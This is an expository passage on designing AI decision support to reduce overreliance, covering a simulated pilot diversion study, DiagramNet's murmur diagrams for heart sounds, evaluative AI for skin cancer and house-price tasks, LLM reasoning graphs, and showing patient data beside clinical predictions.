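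| Display (eight pilots each) | Hanover | Berlin | Elsewhere | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Continuous hints | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Pilots chose Hanover the fewest times with the plain table, the simplest domain display of the four. The table contained no information about traffic either, so pilots who considered traffic were using their own knowledge. It gave them the other facts they needed without pointing them towards an answer.

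The last column slightly weakens the case for the plain table. Two of the seven pilots who avoided Hanover with it did so because Berlin was closer, and did not mention traffic. They chose well without noticing the traffic problem. Five of eight pilots noticed it with the plain table, the same number as with the combined display.

Zhang and colleagues counted a choice of Hanover as overreliance whenever the pilot had not considered traffic. That label fits the two groups that received a recommendation, but the other two groups had none to follow, so their counts measure how often pilots overlooked traffic for other reasons.

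Only three pilots in the recommendations group set the program's suggestions aside and worked out their own options, and they included the two who thought of traffic. The theory of forward reasoning predicts this. But those pilots chose to work that way, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

### How strong is the evidence?

The researchers compared each AI display with the plain table using Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. Seven of the 16 pilots in the plain-table and recommendations groups chose Hanover, and six of those seven were in the recommendations group. If the display made no difference, the same seven would have chosen Hanover in either group, and the uneven split would be due to chance.

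There are 12,870 ways to divide 16 pilots into two groups of eight. In 252 of them the recommendations group gets exactly six of the seven Hanover pilots, and in another 9 it gets all seven. The probability of a result at least this lopsided is therefore

$$p=\frac{\binom{7}{6}\binom{9}{2}+\binom{7}{7}\binom{9}{1}}{\binom{16}{8}}=\frac{252+9}{12{,}870}\approx 0.020.$$

The researchers tested only for an increase in overreliance (a one-sided test) because they expected AI support to cause one. A two-sided test, which would also count an equally large difference in the other direction, doubles the p-value to about 0.04. The usual correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017, and the one-sided value of about 0.02 is just above that. The result is reasonable evidence that the recommendations display led more pilots to Hanover, but it comes from one scenario and 16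 people.

| Comparison | Hanover choices | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations and plain table | 6 and 1 | 0.02 |
| Continuous hints and plain table | 4 and 1 | 0.14 |
| Both and plain table | 3 and 1 | 0.28 |
| Recommendations and both | 6 and 3 | 0.16 |

The second and third comparisons are inconclusive. Pilots with hints chose Hanover four times as often as pilots with the plain table, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half to 28 times as often. The data are compatible with hints having a large harmful effect, no effect, or a modest benefit.

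The last row shows the same test for the comparison that best isolates the effect of order. Pilots made half as many Hanover choices when they saw the situation before the recommendation, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

It is also unclear how the earlier view would have helped on this flight. Pilots had mostly used it to prepare for an emergency that required a quick landing, such as a fire or a sick passenger. Much of that preparation no longer applied when Hamburg closed, because they had plenty of time and needed an airport near their destination. The researchers could not tell from what the pilots said aloud whether the recommendations had influenced the two groups differently.

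### The pull of red

Hints were supposed to leave the decision to the pilot, yet half the pilots who had them without recommendations still chose Hanover. This may be partly because the program used red to highlight the "medium to good" braking conditions on slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports. Pilots with the plain table saw the same words without the colour, and either remarked briefly that the condition was not critical or said nothing about it.

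Many pilots who used one of the AI displays found the red hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway safe. One said she had looked at Hanover because of the red, although she knew that "medium to good" was fine.

Here the warning sign was on Berlin, the better airport. In the earlier calculations of a display's value, a false alarm did harm by leading people to reject good advice. In the Hamburg case, a false alarm about Berlin could also do harm by making the flawed alternative look better by comparison. The pilots knew enough to dismiss the alarm, and did so when asked about the runway, but it still affected which airports they considered.

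Highlighting does not always have this effect. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, adding written reasoning to the AI's suggestions significantly increased overreliance, while highlighting parts of the text had no measurable effect. The results may differ because highlighting a passage only shows people where to look, whereas red in a cockpit means something is wrong. A designer could mark a wet runway in a neutral colour and keep red for conditions that rule out a landing.

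### Did recommendations save time?

Pilots often have little time to decide, so a display that takes longer to use could be dangerous even if it improves their reasoning. Zhang and colleagues timed each decision from when the pilot opened the display or switched it to emergency mode until the pilot announced an airport.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Engine failure | Compared with the plain table, pilots were faster by 85 seconds with recommendations (p = 0.066), 99 seconds with hints (p = 0.025) and 119 seconds with both (p = 0.006) |
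| Medical emergency | Pilots with both were 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone (p = 0.073); the plain table was about as fast as recommendations or hints |
| Hamburg closure | No significant difference (p = 0.66) |

Pilots did not decide faster with recommendations alone than with hints in any scenario. Those who had not prepared still had to check the recommendation. In the medical emergency, many pilots with the combined display had already picked out Casablanca as the place to go if something urgent happened. When the program also recommended it, they could treat this as confirmation and decide.

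Two of these results are significant only by a looser standard than usual (p below 0.1). Timing also began after the normal-flight phase, so it left out the time that pilots in two of the groups had already spent studying the airports. This is a fair way to measure delay in an emergency, but the combined display may have moved some of the work earlier without reducing the total. The extra attention to airports during normal flight would not be worthwhile if it distracted a crew from flying.

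The confirmation saved time over the Atlantic, but it could do harm on a flight like the one to Hamburg if the pilot and the program had both overlooked traffic.

### What the pilots valued

Thirty of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was getting an overview of a lot of information quickly. Many European pilots learn a procedure called FOR-DEC, in which they collect the facts, list the options and weigh the risks and benefits before they decide, act and check. Several pilots said that some crews fill in a similar table by hand, which the plain table already did for them.

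Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while eleven rejected them or saw little use in them. All the pilots accepted the highlights in principle, but seven stressed that they had to make sense.

The pilots mostly asked what the numbers covered. Seventeen asked questions such as whether the flying time included the approach or whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why the program had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted the criteria. A column headed "fuel" can mislead a pilot who assumes it includes the reserve, so a domain display also needs explanations, though of its facts rather than of the model.

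The pilots also suggested ways to keep their own reasoning part of the decision. Some wanted the program to hold back its recommendation until they had reached a decision. One captain compared this to good crew practice, in which the captain avoids naming an airport first because the first officer may then simply agree. Another pilot wanted an empty column for considerations that the program did not cover. On the Hamburg flight, the crew might have used it for traffic.

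Opinions like these help designers, but they don't show which display is safest. Fourteen pilots said recommendations and ranking helped them focus on good options. That focus is usually an advantage, but it was a disadvantage on the way to Hamburg.

### How far the results reach

The simulated flights left out much of a real diversion. Participants worked without the second pilot an airliner normally has, who might have mentioned traffic. They lacked some of their usual tools, spoke to a researcher instead of air traffic control, and did not have to fly to the airport they chose. They also had only a few minutes with the continuous display before each emergency, far less than a crew would have on a long flight.

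Other features of the study could have made the problem easier or harder to spot. The researchers told pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table, which crews might forget after months of use. But they also deliberately made Hanover tempting. The first two recommendations were good, which may have lowered the pilots' guard, though the same would be true of most reliable systems.

The "AI" was a hand-tuned scoring formula, which Zhang and colleagues consider as opaque to a pilot as a neural network. Its errors would be easier to anticipate than a learned model's, though, because it always ignored traffic, and a pilot could learn that once and remember it. A learned model may handle traffic properly on one flight and badly on the next.

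### Later work on supporting the process

Zhang and colleagues proposed a broader approach, process-oriented support, in which designers help people with the hardest part of a decision instead of recommending an answer. For pilots, the hardest part is gathering information. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) review several such projects and write that continuous hints led to less overreliance than recommendations. The Hamburg result is too weak to support that claim, since four of eight pilots chose Hanover with hints and six of eight did with recommendations (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.30).

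They also report that in earlier experiments, overreliance on recommendations grew with repeated use, even when sessions were short and spread over a longer period. They expect process-oriented support to counter this by keeping people involved. The pilot study can't confirm this because each pilot used the display on a single occasion. Pilots might also stop noticing the highlights in a table once they become familiar.

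The same review describes an experiment with language models that Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in full in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*. Participants chose investment funds to suit an investor's profile. One tool, RecommendAI, suggested funds with a short explanation of each. With the other, ExtendAI, participants first wrote down their plan and their reasons, and the AI then added comments to what they had written.

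People had slightly better diversified portfolios, and made fewer trades, when they wrote their plan first. They found ExtendAI's comments easier to understand because they addressed their own reasoning. But the other tool's recommendations gave them more new ideas, and preferences split evenly between the two tools. Some people had trouble using ExtendAI's comments because they had already settled on a plan.

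People can anchor on early advice, but they may have stopped listening by the time late advice arrives. Zhang and Reicherts think the best moment may be when someone has a rough idea but is still weighing it up. In a thesis on AI decision support, Zhang likewise concluded that recommendations can help but should come towards the end of the process. In their guidelines for air traffic control, Cocchioni and colleagues instead favour giving advice before the controller decides. The two fields may need different timing, because a controller may have half a minute to deal with a conflict, while the Hamburg crew had about an hour.

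In a larger experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared recommendations with a design that supports people in examining hypotheses, using 290 online participants. Both groups performed equally well overall, so comparing performance alone would have missed an effect of the recommendations. People who received them were satisfied with less evidence, which changed the kinds of error they made. Experts were just as susceptible as novices. The two designs differ in more than order, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of order, but a similar shift could explain why a pilot might accept Hanover after three reassuring facts when the program recommends it, yet keep searching when the program says nothing.

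Newer work on diversions has not yet tested this. *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, presented by Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz at a German aerospace congress in 2025, describes a display from the German Aerospace Centre that filters and ranks airports after a technical failure. The display colours each runway green or red and shows the reason when the user points at the runway. Giving the reason may not cancel the colour's effect, since pilots on the Hamburg flight could read why Berlin was marked red and many still found the red hard to ignore.

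Fourteen pilots tried the prototype in two scenarios over a video call and mostly rated it favourably. A view that compared airports with coloured bars was less popular, because most pilots found it complex and thought it would take practice to read. Thirteen said the filter for airports their airline uses did not cover what an airline needs, and they suggested adding things like maintenance, medical care and a second runway in case one closed. The ranking used five factors, which did not include traffic. Paul and colleagues did not test urgent emergencies or deliberately wrong rankings, so the study shows what pilots would like to see but not whether they would notice another mistake like the Hanover one.

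## Diagrams and evidence for competing hypotheses

The pilots on the Hamburg flight knew why the airport had closed and had to decide where to go. A doctor who hears an odd sound through a stethoscope first has to work out its cause. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this abductive reasoning, or reasoning from a surprising observation to a cause that would explain it.

*Diagrammatization* (Lim, Cahaly and colleagues, 2023) breaks the process into four steps. The doctor observes a murmur, which is an extra sound in the patient's heartbeat. The doctor then proposes diseases that could cause a murmur, tests how well each explains this one, and chooses the best match. In data-frame theory, each candidate disease is a frame.

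The choice is provisional because the right disease may be missing from the list, and because a rare disease can be less likely than a common one even when it matches the recording slightly better.

### What a heat map leaves to the doctor

A healthy heartbeat makes two sounds, "lub" and "dub", as valves close. The heart pumps blood out between the lub and the dub (systole) and refills between the dub and the next lub (diastole). In aortic stenosis, a stiff valve narrows the heart's outlet, which causes a murmur during systole that grows louder and then fades. In mitral regurgitation, a different valve leaks, which causes a murmur that stays about equally loud during systole.

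Suppose an AI system diagnoses aortic stenosis from a heart sound recording and displays a heat map, which colours the parts of the recording that most influenced the diagnosis. If the map colours the whole murmur, it shows the doctor where to look, but a map for mitral regurgitation could colour the same stretch. The doctor still has to think of the possible diseases, remember how each one sounds and compare those sounds with the recording.

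The map that Lim and colleagues made for a real case of aortic stenosis was less tidy. It marked the lub, the dub, scattered moments in the murmur and, for no obvious reason, the end of the recording.

A heat map may not reliably reflect what the model has learned. According to *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), some heat maps stay the same when researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers.

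### Fitting a shape to each disease

Medical students learn to sketch heart murmurs as simple shapes that show loudness over time. They draw the murmur of aortic stenosis, for instance, as a diamond between the lub and the dub. Lim and colleagues built a neural network, DiagramNet, that fits the shape for each candidate disease to a heart recording and draws the one for the disease it diagnoses.

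They wrote each shape as a series of straight lines. In the table, $\tau_1$ is when the murmur starts, later values of $\tau$ are when its slope changes, $\pi_0$ is its loudness at the start, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are slopes. The notation $(x)_+$ means $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. Each function applies only while the murmur lasts.

| Diagnosis | Phase | Murmur | Loudness at time $t$ |
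|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | None | $0$ |
| Mitral regurgitation | Systole | Level | $\pi_0$ |
| Aortic stenosis | Systole | Rises, then falls | $\pi_0+\pi_1(t-\tau_1)-(\pi_1+\pi_2)(t-\tau_2)_+$ |
| Mitral valve prolapse | Systole | Short click, then level | $\pi_0+\pi_1(t-\tau_1)-2\pi_1(t-\tau_2)_+ + \pi_1(t-\tau_3)_+$ |
| Mitral stenosis | Diastole | Click, level rumble, then a rise | As for prolapse, plus $\pi_2(t-\tau_4)_+$ |

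In aortic stenosis, the loudness rises with slope $\pi_1$ until $\tau_2$. After that, the last term cancels the rise and makes the loudness fall with slope $\pi_2$.

DiagramNet takes one second of sound, marks where the murmur is and makes a first diagnosis. It then starts with a rough version of every shape (for aortic stenosis, it puts the peak at the loudest moment) and adjusts the times and slopes until the shape is as close as possible to the recording. If $a(t)$ is the measured loudness, $n$ the number of measurements in the murmur and $\theta$ the set of times and slopes, the remaining error for disease $y$ is

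$$d_y=\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_t\bigl(f_y(t;\theta)-a(t)\bigr)^2.$$

Suppose a murmur has a loudness of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 at five equally spaced moments. A rising and falling shape, as expected in aortic stenosis, can pass through all five points, so its error is zero. A level line, as expected in mitral regurgitation, fits best at the average, 2.6, where its mean squared error is 2.24. The lower error is evidence for aortic stenosis over mitral regurgitation.

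A more flexible shape can fit a murmur well even when it represents the wrong disease. The mitral stenosis function can match any prolapse murmur by leaving out the final rise, so only the timing separates the two diseases. DiagramNet takes the timing from its own first diagnosis, recording the murmur as diastolic if that diagnosis was mitral stenosis and as systolic otherwise. This part of the test therefore relies on the diagnosis it should be testing. A doctor can instead check the timing by looking at the recording to see whether the murmur comes before or after the dub.

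A small network then uses the five errors and the timing to make a second diagnosis, and a final step combines the two diagnoses.

### How much the shapes contribute

Lim and colleagues compared DiagramNet with simpler networks on the same recordings.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, using the sound wave and its loudness | 86.0% |
| Ordinary network, using a picture of the sound's pitch over time | 87.3% |
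| Network that also marks the murmur | 91.7% |
| Network that also reconstructs the murmur's loudness | 94.8% |
| DiagramNet, first diagnosis | 95.9% |
| DiagramNet, shapes and timing only | 84.8% |
| DiagramNet, final diagnosis | 96.8% |

Diagnosing from the shapes and timing alone worked slightly worse than using an ordinary network, and combining them with the first diagnosis added 0.9 percentage points. Most of DiagramNet's advantage came from its first diagnosis, probably because the researchers had also trained it to locate murmurs.

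The 0.9 points correspond to about 65 of the 7,262 one-second clips in the test. But those clips overlap and come from only about 500 recordings, so a handful of recordings could account for the whole gain. (The full dataset has 1,000 recordings, 200 for each of the five diagnoses, and no recording contributed clips to both training and testing.)

The murmur regions that DiagramNet marked matched the human annotations with an overlap score of 0.815, where 1 is perfect. The best of the simpler networks scored 0.769. The average squared error of the drawn shapes was 0.0008, compared with 0.0062 for the network that reconstructed the loudness. Lim and colleagues call both metrics measures of faithfulness, but they measure how well the drawing matches the murmur, not how much the diagnosis depended on the drawing.

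For one recording of mitral valve prolapse, for example, the errors in fitting each shape, in millionths, were 2.5 for aortic stenosis, 3.3 for prolapse, 3.3 for mitral stenosis, 4.3 for mitral regurgitation and 7.5 for no murmur. The paper's text describes the prolapse and mitral stenosis shapes as the best fits, but by these figures aortic stenosis fitted better than either. DiagramNet still correctly diagnosed prolapse, with almost complete certainty. A doctor who believed that the program simply chooses the closest shape would misunderstand how it reached this diagnosis.

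### Seven medical students

Lim and colleagues tested the diagrams with seven medical students in their fourth or fifth year. Together the students worked through 40 cases. In each case, they listened to the recording and looked at the sound wave, gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, and then saw an explanation. The explanation was a murmur diagram drawn over the sound wave, a heat map of pitch and time, or a simpler heat map of time alone.

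The students diagnosed about four in five cases correctly by themselves. They agreed with the AI in 36 of the 40 cases before seeing any explanation. After the explanation, they trusted the AI in 12 of 14 cases with the murmur diagram, 8 of 13 with the simple heat map and 5 of 13 with the detailed one. Six of the seven students found the murmur diagram the most convincing.

For simplicity, the researchers included only cases that the AI diagnosed correctly. More trust in the AI was therefore always justified, and the study can't show whether the diagram would have helped anyone catch a wrong diagnosis. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that heat maps were also a weak comparison. They suggest comparing the diagram with a few words, such as "the murmur rises and then falls", which might have worked just as well.

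Some students did compare the drawings with what they knew. One objected to a mitral stenosis diagram because he had expected a more rectangular shape. Another wanted to know where on the chest the murmur was loudest and how it lined up with the pulse. DiagramNet uses neither fact, so a doctor who has examined the patient can check its diagnosis against both.

### Who should do the reasoning?

Lim and colleagues want software to carry out all four steps of abductive reasoning, so that the doctor only has to read and acknowledge the result. Tim Miller starts from the same account of abduction in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* but wants the person to stay in charge of the reasoning.

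Miller asks readers to imagine two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you which decision is right and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you bring up. When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

Miller calls software that works like Prudence "evaluative AI". It may narrow a long list of options, but it leaves the choice to the person and provides evidence for and against whichever option they want to examine.

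An ordinary model explanation helps a doctor understand why the system produced the diagnosis "melanoma", while evaluative AI helps the doctor understand why the patient's skin looks as it does. Evaluative AI is particularly useful to someone who has rejected a recommendation and still needs an answer.

Miller recommends the approach for fairly infrequent decisions with significant consequences, where people have time to explore. It would be a poor match for a controller who has 30 seconds to respond.

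### Correcting a feature

In their prototype for diagnosing skin cancer, Zheng and colleagues turn evaluative AI into three functions:

$$E=f(I),\qquad \mathcal{H}=r(E),\qquad s(E,H)\in[0,1].$$

The first function, $f$, extracts evidence $E$ from raw information $I$, for example by listing the features of a mole from a photograph. The second, $r$, retrieves the hypotheses worth considering given the evidence. The third, $s$, scores how well each hypothesis explains the evidence.

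Each extracted feature has a heat map, and the user can correct the feature or mark a suspicious area that the model overlooked. The user can also add a diagnosis to the list, and can remove a piece of evidence or move it from "for" to "against". The prototype uses blue for features the user has confirmed and grey for the rest, which helps to distinguish the model's own readings from those a person has checked.

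In the paper's illustration, melanoma joins the list after the user refines a feature. A simplified calculation with made-up weights shows how this could happen. Suppose the model finds a regular network of pigment and no irregular streaks. The user looks at the photograph, sees irregular streaks at the edge of the mole and corrects the feature. Each diagnosis has a total $z_H$, the sum of the weights of the features present, and its score is

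$$s(E,H)=\frac{e^{z_H}}{\sum_{H'}e^{z_{H'}}}.$$

| | Ordinary mole | Melanoma | Seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of regular pigment network | +1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Weight of irregular streaks | −1.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Score before the correction | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| Score after the correction | 26% | 72% | 2% |

Suppose also that the program lists diagnoses, starting with the most likely, until their scores add up to at least 80%. At first it lists only an ordinary mole. After the correction, it lists melanoma followed by an ordinary mole.

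The prototype chooses its list of diagnoses with conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set the cut-off so that the list includes the right one a chosen share of the time. That guarantee covers lists based on the model's own readings and may not hold once a user has edited those readings.

The correction helps only if the user is right. Someone who mistakes a hair for a streak would change the ranking just as much, and the screen would then appear to support the mistake. Even if the user confirms every feature, the weights remain untested. The model also has no feature for growth over time, so if a patient mentions that the mole has doubled in size since the summer, the doctor has to take that into account separately.

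Zheng and colleagues present a prototype but no user evaluation. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes an earlier tool that also generates evidence for and against each skin cancer diagnosis. The controlled tests of evaluative AI have used simpler tasks that don't require medical training.

### A test with house prices

In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), 302 people decided whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. They saw six facts about each house, and a model supplied evidence that these facts favoured one price or another. The weight of a fact $x$ as evidence for a hypothesis $h$ was

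$$\text{woe}(h\mid x)=\log\frac{P(x\mid h)}{P(x\mid \text{not }h)}.$$

If 60% of high-priced houses were very well built and only 15% of the others were, good construction would have a weight of $\log 4$, or about 1.4, in favour of a high price. A fact that was equally common in both groups would have a weight of zero.

The model adds these weights together as if the facts were independent. If newer houses also tend to be better built, adding the weights for age and construction partly counts the same evidence twice. Le and colleagues point out that experts can ignore evidence they know to be irrelevant. For instance, a doctor should ignore thick hair in a photograph of a mole, even if a model gives it a lot of weight.

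One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the recommendation. The evaluative AI group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a recommendation. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them.

| Measure | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence for the hidden recommendation | Evidence for all three prices |
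|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities people give and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. The group using evaluative AI scored significantly better than either of the other two groups, and all three took about 18 minutes.

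Compared with the recommendation, evaluative AI reduced overreliance by 20.6 percentage points and increased underreliance by 6.6. When the model is wrong half the time, the benefit outweighs the harm. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right with probability $p$, and everyone who rejected a wrong prediction picked the right price instead, the gain in correct answers would be $20.6(1-p)$ points and the loss would be $6.6p$. These are equal when $p$ is about 76%. If the model were right more often than that, people would get more answers right with the recommendation than with evaluative AI.

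In a smaller experiment, 95 people also explained their answers. Those who saw evidence for every price noticed when two prices had similar support, and some then relied on what they knew about houses. But for one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone with that display wrongly chose medium when the price was high.

### Later tests

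*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In this experiment, 375 participants in Germany each judged four people. For each person, they were given 20 facts, such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the chance that the person earned more than the median income.

| Help from the AI | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
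| All the evidence, no recommendation | 0.185 |
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence for and against, opened with buttons (evaluative AI) | 0.230 |

Evaluative AI had the worst average score, close to the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%. However, the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.154), so the study doesn't establish that Evaluative AI did harm. People using it took about 52 seconds per decision, compared with 41 for those who had no help or only a recommendation.

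The buttons may have been part of the problem, since only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened the evidence in every round. The evidence may also have distracted people from the facts. When participants described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned about three of the person's characteristics on average, while those with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6.

In both experiments, the "evidence" was a model's explanation of what each fact implied. Kornowicz used SHAP values, sorted into arguments for and against. People could compare these with the facts on the screen but got no new facts. An item counts as evidence here only if it would still be true with the AI switched off. A person's age is therefore evidence about their income, while the bar showing its effect on the prediction is a model explanation.

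Benk and Miller measured how much less evidence people require when they receive recommendations. Their participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes:

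$$d'=Z(H)-Z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\bigl[Z(H)+Z(F)\bigr].$$

Here $H$ is the share of real themes that people accept, $F$ is the share of false themes they accept, and $Z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose one person accepts 70 of 100 real themes and 10 of 100 false ones, while another accepts 90 and 30. Both are right 160 times out of 200, and both have a $d'$ of 1.81. But $c$ is 0.38 for the first person, who is more cautious, and −0.38 for the second.

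Recommendations lowered $c$ by 0.19 compared with no AI, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. When people explored the evidence without a recommendation, $c$ changed by a non-significant 0.09, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who only received a recommendation. Experts were just as susceptible as novices, but the experts in this study were members of the public who knew more about this sort of puzzle, so the result may not carry over to dermatologists.

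A lower threshold isn't always bad. A doctor who needs less evidence to suspect melanoma will order more unnecessary biopsies but miss fewer cancers, while one who needs less evidence to call a mole harmless will miss more cancers.

### Drawing a language model's reasons

Language models can also write out reasons for an answer, and designers can turn those reasons into a diagram. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 arrange its reasons as a graph, with premises leading to intermediate conclusions and then to an answer. Colours and line styles distinguished support from objections.

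The experiment included 204 people. About half solved logic puzzles in words, and the rest solved puzzles about visual patterns. Each person answered 15 questions, saw the model's reasons as either a graph or organised text, and could then change their answer. The reasons supported a wrong answer for five of the 15 questions. The graph and the text had the same content, so the experiment isolates the effect of the format.

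| Effect of a graph compared with text | Word puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong answer | 14 points less often | No significant difference |
| Correcting the AI's error | 13 points more often | 23 points less often |
| Rejecting a right answer | No significant difference | 19 points more often |
| Satisfaction | Lower | Higher |

On the word puzzles, the graph helped only with the harder questions, where people followed wrong answers 20 points less often than with text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the graph made it easier to trace each step and find the faulty one. On the visual puzzles, the graph turned shapes into statements, which people had to connect back to the picture. They spent less time on these puzzles with a graph than with text (28 seconds against 37) but found the graph more helpful. A designer who relied on people's opinions would have given both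 groups the worse format.

To make this kind of graph, the software gives the language model a question and an answer and asks for an argument that leads to the answer. In a preliminary check, the model also supplied arguments for randomly chosen wrong answers when the researchers asked for them. The graph is therefore not independent evidence about the domain, and drawing arrows between the model's statements doesn't make them more likely to be true. The graph also may not show how a model would reach an answer by itself.

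People could find errors in the graphs because the puzzles contained all the facts they needed. If a box gave the wrong time for someone's walk, they could check it against the question. In the preliminary check, 43% of the graphs for wrong answers contained false or invented evidence and 50% contained a conclusion that didn't follow. A box that reads "the mole has an irregular border" is harder to check because a dermatologist needs the photograph, and a reader without training may not know what counts as irregular.

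### When a familiar diagram supports a wrong diagnosis

A diagram that doctors already know how to read could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. In a case of aortic stenosis, one student using DiagramNet had seen the murmur as level. After DiagramNet's red shape appeared, the student could clearly see the murmur rise and fall, and said, "I blocked out the fact that this is an up-slope/down-slope." The AI was right, so the diagram corrected a mistake. But if DiagramNet had drawn the same shape over a level murmur, the student might have started to see a rise and fall that wasn't there.

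The fitting method adds to the danger because it produces a tidy shape for every disease, however badly the disease explains the sound. In the prolapse recording, a doctor who saw only the prolapse shape would have had no reason to suspect that aortic stenosis fitted better. DiagramNet can draw the other diseases' shapes on request. Showing them from the start, with the size of each error, would let doctors see when diseases fit about equally well, but it would also give them more to read and more reasons to reject a correct diagnosis.

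Comparing shapes still won't reveal an error that affects all of them. If the program marks the wrong part of the recording as the murmur, it fits every shape to the wrong sound. To catch this, the doctor has to check the recording itself or another source, such as an ultrasound scan of the valves.

Skin cancer models have a similar weakness. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers* cites a study in which a surgeon's ink marks on the skin raised a certified model's melanoma scores. The share of harmless moles it classified correctly fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. In a prototype like Zheng and colleagues', ink could lead the model to report irregular streaks, and the user would see a familiar sign of melanoma with no mention of ink. The heat map might help if it highlighted the ink, which a dermatologist would recognise immediately.

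Some diagrams could rely more on measurement. Lim and colleagues propose drawing the signs doctors use to recognise melanoma on the photograph itself. To show asymmetry, software would trace the mole's outline, fold it along an axis and shade the area where the halves don't overlap. To show size, it would draw a circle around the mole and compare the circle's diameter with the usual limit of 6 millimetres. A dermatologist can see at a glance whether the outline follows the edge of the mole, and if it does, the measurements hold whatever the AI's diagnosis is.

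Patients may need more help. *SketchXplain* (2026) describes sketches of the same signs for people without medical training. Its researchers interviewed users but did not run a timed test, because people would have needed substantial training to read the sketches quickly.

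## Patient data and medical research beside clinical predictions

The outline of a mole stays the same whatever an AI system concludes from it. Much of a hospital record has the same advantage, since blood pressure readings and drug doses are facts about the patient rather than the model.

*AI Told a Nurse to Load a Dialysis Patient with Fluids* describes an elderly woman whose blood pressure was dangerously low when she reached a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An AI system there marked her as a likely case of sepsis, in which the body reacts to an infection so strongly that it damages its own organs and may die. The hospital's protocol called for intravenous fluids at once. Adam Hart, a nurse with 14 years' experience, noticed that she had a dialysis catheter, which suggested that her kidneys couldn't remove extra fluid. The charge nurse pressed him to follow the protocol anyway.

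The AI system may have been right about sepsis, but the standard treatment could have harmed the patient, because fluid that the kidneys can't remove may collect in the lungs. Hart found the problem by looking at the patient. A list of her treatments beside the alert could also have revealed it, if somebody had already recorded the dialysis.

### What each kind of evidence could reveal

Suppose a man is recovering from bowel surgery and an AI system rates his risk of sepsis as low. His last four sets of readings are as follows.

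| Time | Heart rate (beats per minute) | Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | Heart rate divided by pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 78 | 126 | 0.62 |
| 20:00 | 84 | 120 | 0.70 |
| 22:00 | 91 | 113 | 0.81 |
| 00:00 | 98 | 106 | 0.92 |

An alarm that sounds when the heart rate goes above 100 or the pressure falls below 100 would stay silent all evening. But the heart rate is rising while the pressure falls, and the ratio of heart rate to pressure, called the shock index, has left its usual range of about 0.5 to 0.7. A nurse who saw the trend would have a reason to doubt the low rating. *Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy* makes a similar point about children, for whom a change from their own baseline may matter more than any population-wide threshold.

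Other information could reveal other errors.

| Shown beside the prediction | Error it could expose | Error it could not expose |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in vital signs and tests | A low risk score for a patient who is steadily getting worse | A justified alarm that names the wrong cause, since bleeding can produce the same trend as sepsis |
| Reference ranges | A score that rests on an impossible value, such as a potassium level of 40 typed in place of 4.0 | A low score for someone whose pressure of 115 looks normal but is usually 170 |
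| Treatments given | A reassuring score that rests on a steady heart rate, when a drug is holding the rate down | An error that depends on a treatment nobody recorded |
| Similar patients | A predicted risk far from what happened to comparable people | An error due to a difference that the matching ignored |
| Relevant studies | Advice to use a treatment that worked only in a different kind of patient | A diagnosis that rests on misread or outdated test results |

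Comparisons with similar past patients can mislead doctors. If software had matched the woman in Henderson to earlier patients by age, temperature and blood pressure, most of them would probably have had kidneys that worked, unlike hers. Their good results with fluids would have supported the wrong treatment. Doctors also tend to treat sicker patients more aggressively. If 30 of 100 similar patients given a drug died, compared with 10 of 100 not given it, the drug may still have helped, because the treated patients may have been much sicker to begin with.

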